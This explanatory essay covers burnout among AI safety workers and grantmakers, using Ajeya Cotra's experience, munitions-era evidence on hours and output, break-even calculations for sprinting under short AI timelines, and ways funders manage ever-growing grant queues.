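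A larger count covered 647 current and former participants in nine fellowships that could lead directly to a job. Of these, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship, and 72 (11%) had done one afterwards. These figures don't measure how often people reapply, because they leave out everyone who applied for another fellowship without success, and some of the people counted were still on their first fellowship. A second fellowship also doesn't necessarily mean someone is stuck, since some career changers may need six months of training rather than three.

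AI safety programmes expected to provide 2,000 to 2,500 fellowship places in 2026. Each place lasts a few months at most, so the number of places can't be compared directly with the estimated 1,100 full-time staff at AI safety organisations in 2025. If every place were full-time and lasted 12 weeks, fellows would do roughly 520 years of work, nearly half of what those staff do in a year. The real figure may be lower because some places are part-time, but temporary work is still a large part of the field. Postdocs also have insecure jobs, though their contracts tend to last for years.

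Bad working conditions usually affect more than one person. If three people with the same manager are exhausted and their colleagues on another team are fine, the manager is a more likely cause than worry about AI risk. Strain that begins with a new role, or eases when a contract is renewed, is also probably related to the job.

### Ajeya Cotra's case

Ajeya Cotra's years at Coefficient Giving show how to weigh these explanations against each other. She joined in 2016, when it was called Open Philanthropy, and worked mostly on research for more than six years before making her first grant. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose charitable foundation had promised money to hundreds of people, collapsed in late 2022. Open Philanthropy invited those affected to apply for emergency funding, and Cotra made about 50 grants in roughly six weeks. She liked parts of the work but could not look deeply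 into any one grant.

In late 2023, Cotra took charge of grants for technical AI safety research, after everyone who had worked on them had left. In an interview recorded in 2025, she told 80,000 Hours that many earlier decisions had relied on rules of thumb, such as whether an applicant was a good researcher who cared about safety. She wanted to know how each line of research would help prevent AI from taking over, and to be able to defend her answer in a long argument with sceptics on either side.

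Meeting that standard could take months, during which little money would go out. Cotra also took seriously a second objection, that the funder would still be uncertain after all that work and would still want to diversify its grants, so it might as well do so at the start. She compromised by deciding quickly on renewals and on applicants the organisation already knew, while putting much more thought into a request for proposals for better tests of AI agents. That request led to $25 million in grants, and a broader one issued alongside it led to another $2 million to $3 million.

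Meanwhile, Cotra was losing support. Holden Karnofsky, who had run the AI team and managed her, left around the time she moved into grantmaking. He had spent a lot of time arguing with her about the substance of her work. The remaining leaders had less time and knew less about AI. She wrote them a long memo about her approach, hoping they would argue with it, but they had some doubts and more or less told her to go ahead if she wanted to. She felt lonely and cut off from the centre of the organisation.

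She tried to build her own team, but her plan was still vague, so it was hard to find people who shared it. She also struggled to delegate because others didn't do things quite as she wanted. Looking back, she thought she might have got through the grants for AI tests faster by herself.

In September 2024 Cotra began a four-month sabbatical. Near the end she planned to write independently, but she came back to help Emily Oehlsen, the new director of the organisation's work on global catastrophic risks. Oehlsen gave her questions whose answers would inform decisions, so Cotra could see how her work fitted into the whole. In 2025 Cotra said she was working more than she had right before the sabbatical, but that it "feels less hard". She later moved to METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do.

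Cotra's working conditions are a better explanation than the amount of work alone, since she did more in 2025 with less strain. In 2023 and 2024 the demands on her grew because she had to run a programme, manage people and prove a new method, and she lost the manager who had been her main source of discussion and feedback. Under Oehlsen she no longer ran a programme or a large team, and she had the close working relationship she wanted.

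Neglected values also fit Cotra's case. During her sabbatical, she concluded that she had been partly fooling herself about how much altruism alone motivated her. She had also joined effective altruism for its intellectual depth and unusual openness, and her job now offered less of both. That may be why she looked at research organisations even after things had improved.

The moral stakes are a weaker explanation because they did not fall between 2024 and 2025, though they may help explain why Cotra often lay awake thinking about work. She also said that she tends to live up to her community's ideals, which for her meant having an important job and working long hours at it. There is little sign that she had lost hope in her grants, and she was fairly happy with the results of the request for AI tests.

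Several things changed at once, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from Oehlsen, from four months of rest or from having no programme to run. Cotra was also praising her current manager in public, to an organisation that her employer funds. But she was frank about her own mistakes, and the basic sequence of events is easy to believe.

Cotra had real doubts about the direction of effective altruism, and they bothered her much more when her daily work was going badly. Someone who thinks the fate of the world is wearing them down could also consider whether problems in their daily work, such as difficult meetings with their manager, are contributing.

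### Questions for sorting a case

Burnout often has more than one cause, partly because it can take both a draining job and a reason not to leave. One writer who burned out in effective altruism had spent about two years in a job that kept getting slightly better and then worse again. The writer thought that most people would have left, but that some stay because their identity depends on the work or because they believe nobody else could do it. A bad manager combined with high moral stakes could therefore be more harmful than either alone.

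It helps to keep a simple two-week log of one's energy before and after each kind of task. A coach who recommends this found that an hour of admin was as tiring as six hours of anything else, which is a much smaller problem than being in the wrong career. If the questions below suggest several causes, it makes sense to start with working conditions, which have the best supporting evidence and which other people can help change.

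1. Do colleagues with the same manager or the same kind of contract have similar trouble, or did yours begin when your role changed? If so, look at working conditions.
2. If a capable colleague solved your most important problem tomorrow, would you mainly feel relieved or overlooked? Relief suggests that the moral stakes are driving you, and feeling overlooked suggests status.
3. Do you believe your project could work? If you don't, but feel hopeful about other parts of life, doubt about the work is a likely cause. If everything seems hopeless, see a doctor.
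4. What did you give up when you joined the field, and does a weekend spent on it make Monday easier? If it does, you may have been neglecting something you need.
5. Do you switch off more easily after an evening with people who don't work on AI, even when you have worked the same hours? If so, you may need more friends outside the field or a different place to live.

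## Working out what another hour or another grant is worth

Someone who knows why they overwork may still think the extra hours are worth it, and in AI safety grantmaking a quick calculation seems to prove them right. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Luke Muehlhauser (posting as lukeprog, 2026) conservatively estimates that a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would move more than $30 million in the first year, and says the total could plausibly pass $100 million.

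A grantmaker who works 45 hours a week for 46 weeks works 2,070 hours a year. Dividing $30 million by that gives about $14,500 an hour, and dividing $100 million gives about $48,000. Even at the lower rate, two hours of television would cost $29,000 and a two-week holiday $1.3 million, so anyone who believed these figures would find it hard to take time off.

### Money moved and value added

The $30 million already exists, and much of it would do some good even if this grantmaker had never taken the job, but the calculation treats the money as if the grantmaker had created it. The value of an hour is its counterfactual impact, which is the good it adds beyond what would have happened anyway.

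Suppose, using invented numbers, that a grantmaker spends 25 hours investigating a $500,000 grant, which comes to $20,000 an hour. There is a 40% chance that nobody else would fund the project. If somebody else would, we assume the grantmaker's work changes nothing. If nobody else would, the funder gets a project worth 20% more than its next-best use of the money, a gain of $100,000. The expected gain is 40% of that, or $40,000, which comes to $1,600 an hour, only 8% of the original $20,000.

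It also matters whether the money is lost or, as Muehlhauser expects, just a year late. If that delay made $30 million 10% less useful, it would cost $3 million, or about $1,450 for each hour the grantmaker works. Someone who expects AI to transform the world within two years would choose a much higher percentage.

Readers of the post disputed how scarce grantmakers are. The blogger Scott Alexander, who has sometimes made grants for another funder, named five organisations that he thought could each do some good with an extra $10 million. If he is right, funders could give away a lot of money with little investigation. Muehlhauser replied that such organisations may want a wider range of funders, have had a grant recently or be waiting in Coefficient's queue. In other cases, more money would do some good, but not enough to clear the funding bar. A large grant that barely clears the bar also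 adds little. If the project in the example were only 2% better than the next-best use of the money, each hour would be worth $160.

Coefficient's hiring suggests that it values a grantmaker's hour at far less than $14,500. Otherwise, it would presumably hire a slightly weaker grantmaker rather than leave a position unfilled. Yet Muehlhauser said that hiring rounds often end with fewer hires than planned because too few applicants are good enough and managers have little time to supervise new hires. Several commenters found this hard to reconcile with the claim that millions of dollars were going unused. One reasonable explanation is that a poor grantmaker can do harm or take up a manager's week, and the amount of money moved per hour doesn't account for either.

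Trying to maximise dollars granted per hour can also push grantmakers towards the wrong tasks, since they would spend all their time approving large renewals. Muehlhauser's team has been spending more time working out which organisations ought to exist and finding founders for them. This takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications, but he thinks it fills gaps that applicants have left open. One commenter, Aaron Scher, wanted more evidence that the search for founders works before accepting that the field needs more grantmakers, since almost everyone thinks their own team needs more capacity.

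After these corrections, the calculation still favours working more, though less strongly. At $1,600 an hour, 15 extra hours a week would add $1.1 million over a year, and most people wouldn't pay even $160 for an hour of rest. Any positive value per hour will favour working more if the calculation leaves out the harm from longer hours. To set a limit, it has to include some estimate of how much people produce at the end of a long week and how that week affects the ones that follow.

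### Evidence on hours and output

The best-known evidence comes from British munitions factories in the First World War. *The Productivity of Working Hours* (Pencavel, 2014) reanalyses records that investigators for a government health committee collected, mostly in 1916. The main set has 122 weekly observations on four groups in one large factory: about 100 women turning fuse bodies, 40 women cutting screw threads, 56 men doing heavy work and 15 teenage boys doing light work. Average weekly hours ranged from 24 to 72.5, depending on the army's demand for shells and on holidays, illness and shortages of material.

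Output rose in proportion to hours up to 49 hours a week. After that, each extra hour added less than the one before, and output peaked at about 63 hours. Workers made about as much in 70 hours as in 56. Spreading the same total hours over seven days, with no Sunday off, cut the week's output by about 10%. Pencavel estimated that six eight-hour days yielded slightly more than seven ten-hour days, despite being 22 fewer hours of work.

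A curve with this shape implies that going from 45 to 60 hours would add about as much output as 10 or 11 ordinary hours, so the extra time would be roughly 70% as productive as the rest. Another of Pencavel's estimates is less favourable to long weeks. According to Soon's *Does an extra hour of work produce an extra hour of output?*, a summary of research on working hours, 1% more hours went with only about 0.17% more output once the week reached 49 hours, and the true figure could be zero. At 0.17%, the 15 extra hours would be about 40% as productive as ordinary ones.

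These estimates rest on very little data, and Pencavel admitted that economists used to thousands of observations might find them almost anecdotal. The factories mostly paid by the piece, and the country was at war, so people may have pushed through fatigue that would otherwise have slowed them. The output figures leave out workers who were off sick, so they may understate the harm. The threshold varies with the job. In a second set of records, on 43 women doing heavier work on shells, output rose steadily with hours and showed no clear threshold, though most of these women worked 45 hours or less.

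Soon describes a modern study by Collewet and Sauermann that found no threshold in 33,123 days of work by call-centre agents. When the same agent worked 1% longer in a day, they handled about 0.9% more calls. Output per hour therefore fell only slightly, but we can learn little about the sixtieth hour of a week from slightly longer days on the phone. Nobody assigned hours at random in either study, so something else, such as a rush of orders or calls, may explain part of the results.

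Long hours one week may also lower output the next. Pencavel (2016), in *Recovery from work and the productivity of working hours*, returned to the munitions workers and compared each week's output with the hours they worked in adjacent weeks. He argues that people need time off to restore their physical, mental and emotional capacities, and do worse afterwards without it. If so, anyone who judges a sprint only by that week's output will overestimate its value.

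The main difference between munitions work and research or grantmaking is that in the latter it is hard to tell when an hour has produced nothing. A tired woman at a lathe could count her fuse bodies at the end of the shift, but a tired researcher may spend an evening on an experiment that was never going to work and still feel productive. *Long-term Productivity for Long-term Impact* (2020), a paper about research software, separates the hours people work from the "effective" hours in which they generate knowledge. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, writes in Interconnects' *Burning out* that overwork leads to narrower and less creative approaches, and that mental sharpness can fade faster than physical performance when people don't rest.

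This is one researcher's impression. Others in AI safety say they have worked 60 hours a week or more for years and got more done because of it, and they may well be right about themselves. But people who tried this and then left the field are less likely to report it, so these accounts are better evidence that people differ than that long weeks are safe. There is no good study of how output changes with hours in AI safety, and the munitions figures are at best a starting point for someone who hasn't tracked their own hours and output.

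### When burnout cancels the gain

The next example also uses invented numbers. A researcher goes from 45 hours a week to 60 for 46 weeks, which adds 690 hours over the year. If those hours are 40% as productive as her usual ones, she gains 276 effective hours.

Now suppose she would lose half a year's work, or 1,035 hours, if she burned out. Dividing 276 by 1,035 gives about 0.27, so the longer week gains her nothing if it raises her chance of burning out by 27 percentage points, for example from 10% to 37%. If she would lose a whole year, a rise of 13 points is enough.

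| Productivity of the extra hours | Effective hours gained | Rise in risk that cancels the gain, if burnout costs half a year | The same, if burnout costs a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 483 | 47 points | 23 points |
| 40% | 276 | 27 points | 13 points |
| 10% | 69 | 7 points | 3 points |

Guthier and colleagues found small effects, so many people would probably stay below 27 points, though nobody has measured how 15 extra hours a week affect a safety researcher's risk. Someone who sleeps well, likes the work and has never come close to burning out could gain from the longer week, at least for a year. The 10% row is more realistic for someone who is already rereading the same paragraph at nine in the evening, and a rise of 3 to 7 points is plausible for them.

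The result also depends on how long the damage lasts. If burnout drove the researcher out of the field for five years, she would lose 10,350 hours, and a rise of less than 3 percentage points in the risk of burnout would cancel the 276 hours she gained. But extra hours early in a career may also teach skills that stay useful for years, and the example leaves out that benefit.

### The case for sprinting

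A year may be the wrong period to plan for if AI timelines are short. Muehlhauser wrote in May 2026 that many employees of leading AI companies increasingly expected AI to take over all AI research and development within a year or two. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, told Tom Reed in a 2026 interview that he expected full superintelligence in roughly two to three years. With timelines this short, someone who burns out in year four loses little, because by then their work can no longer help.

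Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety research nonprofit, took this reasoning further in a 2022 comment on Anna Salamon's *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?* (2022). He thought, with little confidence, that high levels of burnout might be acceptable. He argued that some people are good enough to hire if they work obsessively for 60 hours a week, but not if they work 35. Such a person might do the most good by trying the longer week, even at the risk of burning out and leaving permanently.

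His argument is strongest if later work is worth much less than present work, perhaps because many more people will have joined the field by then. In the researcher's case, halving the value of the hours lost to burnout would raise the break-even from 27 points to 53.

A real deadline is a simpler reason to sprint. If a legislature votes on an AI bill on Thursday, an hour spent briefing a member on Wednesday night might change an amendment, but by Friday it would be too late. Ajeya Cotra's emergency grantmaking after FTX collapsed was this kind of sprint, since she could help applicants immediately and the work ended.

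*Slowing AI: Crunch time* discusses the common claim that time will be more valuable just before companies deploy the most critical models. Some people guess that 90% of the safety work that matters will happen in that period. Anyone who believes this also has a reason to rest beforehand, so that they start the period with plenty of energy and up-to-date skills.

### Uncertain dates

It is hard to pace intense work without knowing how long it will last. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025) describes two forecasting platforms on which the most likely date for artificial general intelligence was around the end of 2027, while the median was 2031. People could plan for either date from the same forecasts, and someone who worked flat out until the end of 2027 might still have more than three years of work left if it arrived in 2031.

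Suppose the period that matters will last either two years or six. A steady worker produces two years' output in the first case and six in the second. Someone who works the 60-hour week for two years, with the extra hours 40% as productive as normal ones, produces about 2.27 years' output. If exhaustion then cuts their output to half the steady worker's, they reach only 4.27 by the end of year six. They would have to be about 87% sure of the short period for the longer hours to produce more on average. If the chance of such exhaustion is only one in four, they would have to be about 47% sure.

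People often give short timelines extra weight because they think their work would make more difference if time is short. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, recommends considering both how likely each scenario is and how much an action would achieve in it, without assuming that actions achieve more when timelines are short.

Salamon's second test, besides the date, was whether people know what to do. Skipping sleep, exercise and time with friends borrows from the future. That can make sense for someone who has five hours to fix a problem they understand. If they have a year, they will usually do better to sleep normally tonight. And if they don't know how to solve the problem, general abilities such as curiosity and a wide knowledge of science are more likely to help than extra hours on one plan, even when time is short.

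In 2022 Salamon would not have been surprised if the period of highest risk was a couple of years away, or more than thirty. She thought most people burning themselves out over AI risk were following plans nobody had good reason to trust, and that they might contribute at least as much by building general abilities. Her example was people exhausting themselves in random machine learning internships.

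In her reply to Shlegeris, Salamon agreed that if a single engineering project would decide the outcome within a year or two, people working 60 hours a week would probably get more done than people working 35. But she didn't think the field was in that position. In her view, no single project mattered most, newcomers could become much more useful in two years, and the work needed people who would notice when a plan had stopped making sense.

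Her point about dates has become weaker since then. In 2022 she correctly doubted that AI would transform the world within two years, but by 2026 many insiders expected a transformation like that soon. Her point about plans doesn't depend on the date. A tester with three days left and a list of known checks has a better reason to work late than a theorist who has no idea which approach will succeed.

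### One final sprint after another

In 2009 Salamon told herself that she only had to work hard for five years, or perhaps ten. By then, she thought, so many people would have joined that her share of the effort would be negligible, so she could cut corners in the meantime. Thirteen years later she still thought her share was significant. A plan to rest after one last push fails if another push follows, and someone who keeps making such plans may end up alternating between overwork and exhaustion.

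*Consider chilling out in 2028* (2025), by a writer who posts as Valentine, argues that this can happen to a whole community. A friend of Valentine's compared talk about AI risk to a Shepard tone, a sound that seems to rise forever but keeps returning to the same notes. Valentine thought people around the LessWrong forum had been frightening each other into action for about two decades, which is too long to live in a state of alarm. The essay proposed stopping to reconsider in January 2028 if things still felt much as they did in mid-2025.

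The first reply pointed out that most people with fairly short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period, so an uneventful 2028 would not show that they were wrong. Valentine's condition may not hold anyway, since less than a year after the essay appeared, Muehlhauser was describing a model that could find and exploit unknown security flaws in every major operating system. Even a justified alarm can be a poor guide to working hours, because ten years of a real emergency tires people as much as ten years of a false one.

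Before a sprint starts, it would help to write down what it is for, when it ends and what would justify extending it. Someone who has extended a sprint three times in a row should judge the schedule as a permanent one.

### Worse judgment

About nine months after his comment to Salamon, Shlegeris wrote in Buck (2023), *A freshman year during the AI midgame*, that he had spent much of the past year feeling exhausted and rushed, and guessed that this had made him less productive. He decided to plan as if he had four years before advanced AI required him to change his work substantially, and three more before it transformed the world. He planned to pace himself like a first-year university student, for whom a month is about 2% of the degree, and to spend about a fifth of his effort learning things with no immediate use.

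Under that plan, the first four years end in April 2027, so his reasons for a relaxed pace may soon no longer apply. But the plan shows that someone can take short timelines seriously without working as many hours as possible. He chose four years even though he expected that phase to last longer.

For a grantmaker, one bad decision can outweigh many hours of good work. In the first example, the investigation added an expected $40,000. If tiredness made the grantmaker about 7 percentage points more likely to fund a project that achieves nothing, the expected loss would cancel that gain. Nobody has measured how much worse grantmakers choose when they are tired, so the 7 points are only a break-even figure.

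Elias Schmied makes a broader version of this argument in *A simple argument for trying less hard* (2026). People working on the long-term future can't be sure whether they are doing good or harm. A safety technique might speed up AI development, and a campaign might turn people against its cause. They therefore need to keep checking whether their work is helping, but people who push very hard towards a goal tend to distort the evidence in its favour and leave themselves less time to think.

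A reader replied that examining your own plans is also a way of trying hard, and that the problem is rushing in a direction chosen in advance. Schmied partly accepted this, and did not claim to know how much less effort anyone should make. The essay offers reasoning but no data. It identifies a risk that counting effective hours would not reveal, since a rested researcher can also work very efficiently on something harmful.

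Holden Karnofsky, who managed Cotra at Coefficient, advises people in Cold Takes' *Jobs that can help with the most important century* to find a good job and work about as hard as they would in any other. He thinks whether they achieve nothing or do enormous good depends on which job they choose, their skill at it and their judgment. In his experience, going "all in" harms people's open-mindedness, mental health and decisions.

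Karnofsky's advice doesn't give a number of hours, so a former investment banker and a former librarian would interpret it very differently. He also wrote it when he thought the chance of AI that could automate science within about 15 years was only somewhat more than 10%. Still, having a reference point outside AI safety is useful to someone who has compared themselves only with colleagues who answer messages at midnight.

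Some people need the opposite advice. Rob Bensinger, replying to Salamon, worried that posts against burnout leave out people who ask too little of themselves and could do harder things without breaking. Another writer, discussing hiking as an analogy for sustainable work, compared having an impact to an endurance hunt, in which it may suddenly be worth running flat out for a while and fine to walk at other times. Varying the pace this way seems to fit the evidence better than always sprinting or never sprinting. The munitions records don't rule out that a 60-hour week can be useful, but they give little support for working 60 hours every week.

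### Where the calculation fails

Most of the numbers in these examples are guesses. A grantmaker rarely knows whether another funder would have stepped in, and can't observe what the next-best grant would have achieved. The researcher doesn't know her own risk of burnout. Someone can choose figures that justify a 70-hour week if they feel guilty about resting, or leaving at three if they dislike the job. It is safer to do the calculation with both a pessimistic and an optimistic guess, and to distrust any conclusion that holds for only one of them.

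An estimate of what a grant is worth can be positive when the true value is negative. One commenter on Muehlhauser's post thought that Coefficient's past grant to OpenAI looked fairly terrible in hindsight. If a grant does harm, every hour spent getting it approved faster also has negative value.

The estimates are more reliable for choosing between tasks than for deciding when to stop. A grantmaker with ten hours left this week can ask whether they would add more by checking a large renewal or a small application that nobody else will read. An error in the estimated value of money affects both options equally, so it matters less.

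These examples also treat rest only as a way to produce more work, and better numbers wouldn't fix that. Around 2016, Salamon wanted a child but decided to wait, because she expected advanced AI soon and thought her work on it mattered. She consulted people she trusted, and for several years the decision seemed to work. She later described ending up in a kind of bleached-out depression and finding it hard to care about anything, and she thought putting off the child was partly responsible.

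Her story is a warning that giving up something so important can also damage the work. But even if she had stayed cheerful and become more productive, she would still have given up years in which she might have been a parent, and a count of her effective hours would have shown only a gain. A grantmaker who wants to be home for dinner shouldn't have to prove that it makes her better at her job.

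## Limiting a queue that never empties

If proposals arrive faster than a grantmaker can decide on them, she will have a backlog in the morning whether she goes home for dinner or stays until nine.

### Why longer hours don't clear the backlog

In the simplest model of a queue, one person handles cases one at a time. As long as her weekly capacity exceeds weekly arrivals, the average time from a case's arrival to its decision is 1/(capacity − arrivals) weeks.

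Suppose a grantmaker can decide on 10 proposals in a 40-hour week, at four hours each.

| Proposals arriving per week | Capacity per week | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 | Half a week |
| 9.5 | 10 | Two weeks |
| 12 | 10 | Keeps rising, as the backlog grows by about 104 a year |
| 12 | 12, by working 20% longer | Never settles |
| 8, after declining four of the twelve at first reading | 10 | Half a week |

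Going from 8 arrivals a week to 9.5 adds 19% to the work but quadruples the wait, because a nearly full week leaves little time to catch up after a busy spell.

Working 20% longer only raises her capacity to 12 proposals a week, the average number that arrive. In a quiet week she runs out of proposals and the spare time is lost, while a busy week still adds to the backlog. If she starts with nothing waiting, she can expect a backlog of about 28 after a year and a larger one after two. This assumes the extra eight hours are as productive as the first forty. If they are 40% as productive, her capacity rises to 10.8 and the backlog grows by about 62 a year.

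Declining four at first reading works only if she does it quickly. The average wait barely changes if each refusal takes 15 minutes, or an hour a week in total, but it doubles to a week if each takes an hour.

She also has to deal with the proposals that have already piled up. If 8 arrive each week and she can handle 10, she would need a year to clear a backlog of 104. Clearing a backlog is one of the better uses for a short sprint, since the work has an end once the intake is under control. Otherwise she can decline part of the backlog at once.

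The formula gives a long-run average, and it holds only if proposals arrive at random at a steady average rate, the time each one takes varies in a particular way (many short cases and a few long ones), one person handles them in order, and nobody can withdraw. Real funders break most of these conditions. Several people share the work, and a deadline can bring in hundreds of proposals in a day. The exact waits are therefore only illustrations, but a backlog will grow under almost any conditions if more cases keep arriving than people can handle.

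### What may enter

Some AI safety funders' queues have grown very quickly. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which made small grants to individuals and new projects, received 211 applications in 2020 and 878 between March 2022 and March 2023, according to *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which uses part-time "recommenders" to advise wealthy donors, received about 120 proposals in its 2025 round and about 200 in 2026. AI tools that draft applications may explain some of the latest rise, but more money was also available.

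A funder with more applications than it can handle can raise its funding bar. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance was meant to stay open indefinitely, but by October 2024 it had brought in more applications than the staff could handle. Coefficient kept it open and announced that it would reject some proposals it would previously have taken further. In January 2026 it closed the call so that staff could spend more time looking for gaps in the field themselves. Luke Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog, said he would rather have had enough staff for both.

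The funding bar also depends on how much money is available. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues report that the LTFF's bar rose at the end of 2022, peaked around September 2023 and then fell as donations arrived. A borderline project could therefore have been refused in September and funded the following spring.

Deadlines turn a constant stream of applications into a batch that evaluators can finish, but applicants have to wait. In *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), one of that year's recommenders complained that SFF ran its main round once a year and took five months from the deadline to a decision. Plans change in that time, and some projects can't start without money. SFF makes faster grants between rounds to reduce this problem, and approved more than $8 million in such grants in April and May 2026.

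A funder can also narrow what it asks for. In its governance call, Coefficient named six subject areas and told people seeking less than $200,000 a year to try other funders first. Some funders hardly take applications at all. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), the Astralis Foundation doesn't accept unsolicited requests, and Macroscopic doesn't respond to most proposals.

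Funders with a narrow intake mostly find what they already know to look for. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026), which introduces the LTFF's successor, argues for taking applications from anyone at any time. The new fund expects a meaningful share of its best grants to be for things it wouldn't have known to ask for, and it expects a few great successes to make up for many grants that achieve little.

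Declining a third of proposals at first reading risks losing one of the few projects that matter most, but an overloaded queue also does harm. Suppose 3 of the 624 proposals that arrive in a year are outstanding, and a quick first reading wrongly rejects one in ten of those. The grantmaker then loses an outstanding project about every three years. If she rejects nothing early, 104 proposals are still waiting at the end of the year, including, on average, half an outstanding project. She may still fund it, but by then she is more than ten weeks behind. Which is worse depends on how good her first reading is and how long a founder can wait.

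Long application forms also reduce the number of applications. The head of the organisation that runs SFF defended its form by arguing that a shorter one would bring more low-effort submissions, which would compete with careful ones for attention. The recommender thought the form also put off promising applicants. Asking for more in stages seems better than using either a long or a short form. Coefficient's governance call began with a form that took about an hour, and only applicants who passed that stage had to write a full proposal, which took another two to six hours.

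### How deeply to look

Spreading attention evenly over a large batch leaves very little for each case. SFF told its 2026 recommenders to expect about 30 hours of work, which comes to nine minutes for each of 200 applications. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that he had taken part four times and sometimes spent several times the expected hours. He still felt badly short of time, and found that nobody could keep track of that many applications at once.

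The recommender who criticised SFF thought they hadn't read any application in full, and said recommenders often relied on AI summaries. SFF replied that recommenders had to skim every proposal but form opinions on only 50. That would leave 36 minutes for each of the 50 if skimming took no time.

*Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) introduces a funding platform that drops the requirement for evaluators to skim every application, so they can stick to subjects they know. However, an unusual application may get nobody's attention. Applications can also carry over to the next round, so missing a deadline delays the applicant but doesn't require a second form.

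AI can help with the first reading by going through all 200 applications in full. Mowshowitz said better tools, including AI, had helped a lot in 2026. But a summary can leave out the odd detail that makes a project worth funding, so it makes sense for a person to read a random sample of the rejected applications in full. Coefficient uses an automatic filter for Project Tailwind, its call for founders of new AI safety organisations. The filter removes submissions that are off topic or appear to be AI-generated. This saves time but could reject someone with a good idea who used a chatbot to improve their English.

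After the first reading, the hours spent on an application should depend on the size of the grant and how hard a mistake would be to undo. Suppose one more reference call has a 2% chance of showing that a grant would be wasted. The call saves $400 on average if the grant is $20,000, and $40,000 if it is $2 million. Funding only the first six months of a project and then reviewing it also limits the loss.

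Some small grants still need careful review. The LTFF gave one researcher $1,500 to rent computing power, and the worst likely result was a failed experiment. It also gave $17,000 for research on security weaknesses in new biotechnology, where a careless publication could help an attacker. For that grant, the evaluator asked an academic in the field for frank feedback, then checked the reasoning with a biosecurity researcher outside academia.

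Larger funders have also cut their investigations. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) says that a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Coefficient approved $10 million for a Fields Medalist's new AI safety institute 12 days after the first conversation, but grantmakers will find it harder to move that fast for someone they have never heard of. Fewer checks will presumably also let through more bad grants.

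### When to stop

Asking what answer would change the decision, before each call or document, is a better way to tell when a case is finished than following curiosity, because more investigation nearly always turns up more facts. If a grantmaker would fund the project whatever a fourth referee said, she can skip the fourth referee. She can also stop reading a weak proposal once nothing in the rest of it would change her decision, since reading on may only make the refusal feel better justified.

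A time limit helps when the answer to that question is unclear. A grantmaker might allow six hours for a $50,000 grant, then fund it, fund a smaller first stage or decline. If she wants more time, she should write down which fact she is waiting for. No one could apply a standard as demanding as Ajeya Cotra's to every case in a busy queue.

Colleagues who disagree can keep a case open for weeks. The LTFF had a rule for settling such disagreements. When one manager strongly supported a $99,330 grant for AI safety websites and two others weren't convinced that it met the bar, the managers voted and the grant passed. The fund generally leaned towards funding a project when one manager was very excited and the rest were neutral, on the theory that this finds more big successes than requiring consensus does. With this approach, the fund will sometimes support a project whose critics were right.

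### Renewals and delegation

Existing grantees come back for more money, so each new grant is likely to add to a later year's queue. Muehlhauser said Coefficient couldn't look into every grantee's latest funding needs every few months.

In a lighter renewal process, grantmakers could check the accounts, compare last year's plans with what happened and consider whether anything important has changed. A new leader, a much larger budget or a missed milestone would lead to a full investigation. Longer grants also help. The LTFF supported one researcher for two years with $40,000 every six months, and year-long grants would have halved the number of decisions. Coefficient recently renewed its support for the research group Epoch AI for three years.

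An old reputation can hide a recent decline. When the LTFF renewed its support for Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, it noted that he hadn't released a new one in the past year. It would have missed this if it had looked only at his reputation. The fund still considered his record strong enough to support him, and he later released a long video that it thought was very good.

Delegation moves decisions out of the queue. On Manifund's platform, outside experts called regrantors each get a budget and can make grants on their own judgment. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* counts 331 grants by 22 regrantors, worth $5.1 million, an average of about $15,000 each. Many paid for small things such as a trip to a conference. An earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* said that Manifund could process grants in days.

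The current bulletin lists 144 grants in 2025 by Manifund, which has an estimated staff of two, and 232 by Coefficient, which has about 75 staff working on AI safety. That is 72 grants per person at Manifund and roughly three at Coefficient. Grants per person is a poor measure of their relative efficiency because Coefficient's average grant was about 40 times larger, its staff do much besides read proposals, and Manifund's count of two leaves out the regrantors.

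Regrantors can also duplicate each other's work. Five of them separately gave money to Forethought, a research organisation. Regrantors may favour people they know, so it helps that Manifund publishes their grants and the reasons for them. One who gave $50,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure disclosed that their employer was working with Lightcone.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) delegates much of the first reading. It guarantees a place in a round only to applicants who have received a "speculation grant", a faster grant that any of about 40 people can approve. Recommenders can let others in, but an applicant who interests no one at this stage will probably go no further.

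Sometimes a different funder should take over a type of case. In September 2026 Coefficient moved its grants for career changes to BlueDot Impact, an AI safety training organisation. In *Closing the LTFF* (2026), the fund's outgoing head wrote that some of the grants he had been most excited about took disproportionate time because they were legally complex or risky for the fund's parent charity. A funder with such cases could refer them to one with fewer restrictions, though applicants may suffer if every funder does the same.

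He also doubted that a lack of evaluator hours was the main obstacle to spending billions of dollars well. He thought the ability to notice important considerations that others had missed mattered more, and that full-time grantmaking was a poor way to develop it. If he is right, clearing the queue faster has limited value, and some of the time it frees should go to other work.

### Refusing people

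Even generous funders refuse most applicants. The LTFF accepted 159 of 825 applications between May 2023 and March 2024, and turned down 153 without a full evaluation. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports that Scott Alexander's grants programme funded 42 of 654 applications.

In *What I didn't expect about being a funder*, James, a grantmaker who funds animal welfare work, writes that he feels lucky to have the job but finds it wearing to keep turning down passionate, hardworking people, some of them friends. Since he started, people have sought his advice more and laughed harder at his jokes, and he has begun to wonder whether old acquaintances who want to meet up are after money. Some groups have told him they would have to lay off staff or close without his funding, but that didn't always happen when he left his funding unchanged.

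Guilt about refusing can make a queue longer. A grantmaker may leave a hopeless proposal unanswered to avoid disappointing the applicant, or investigate it for hours so that the applicant can't call her unfair. James suggests asking what the people or animals a grant is meant to help would want. They would presumably want the money to go where it does the most good, even if that meant an awkward conversation. For an AI safety grantmaker, that could mean declining a friend's project, though she would do better to pass the decision to a colleague.

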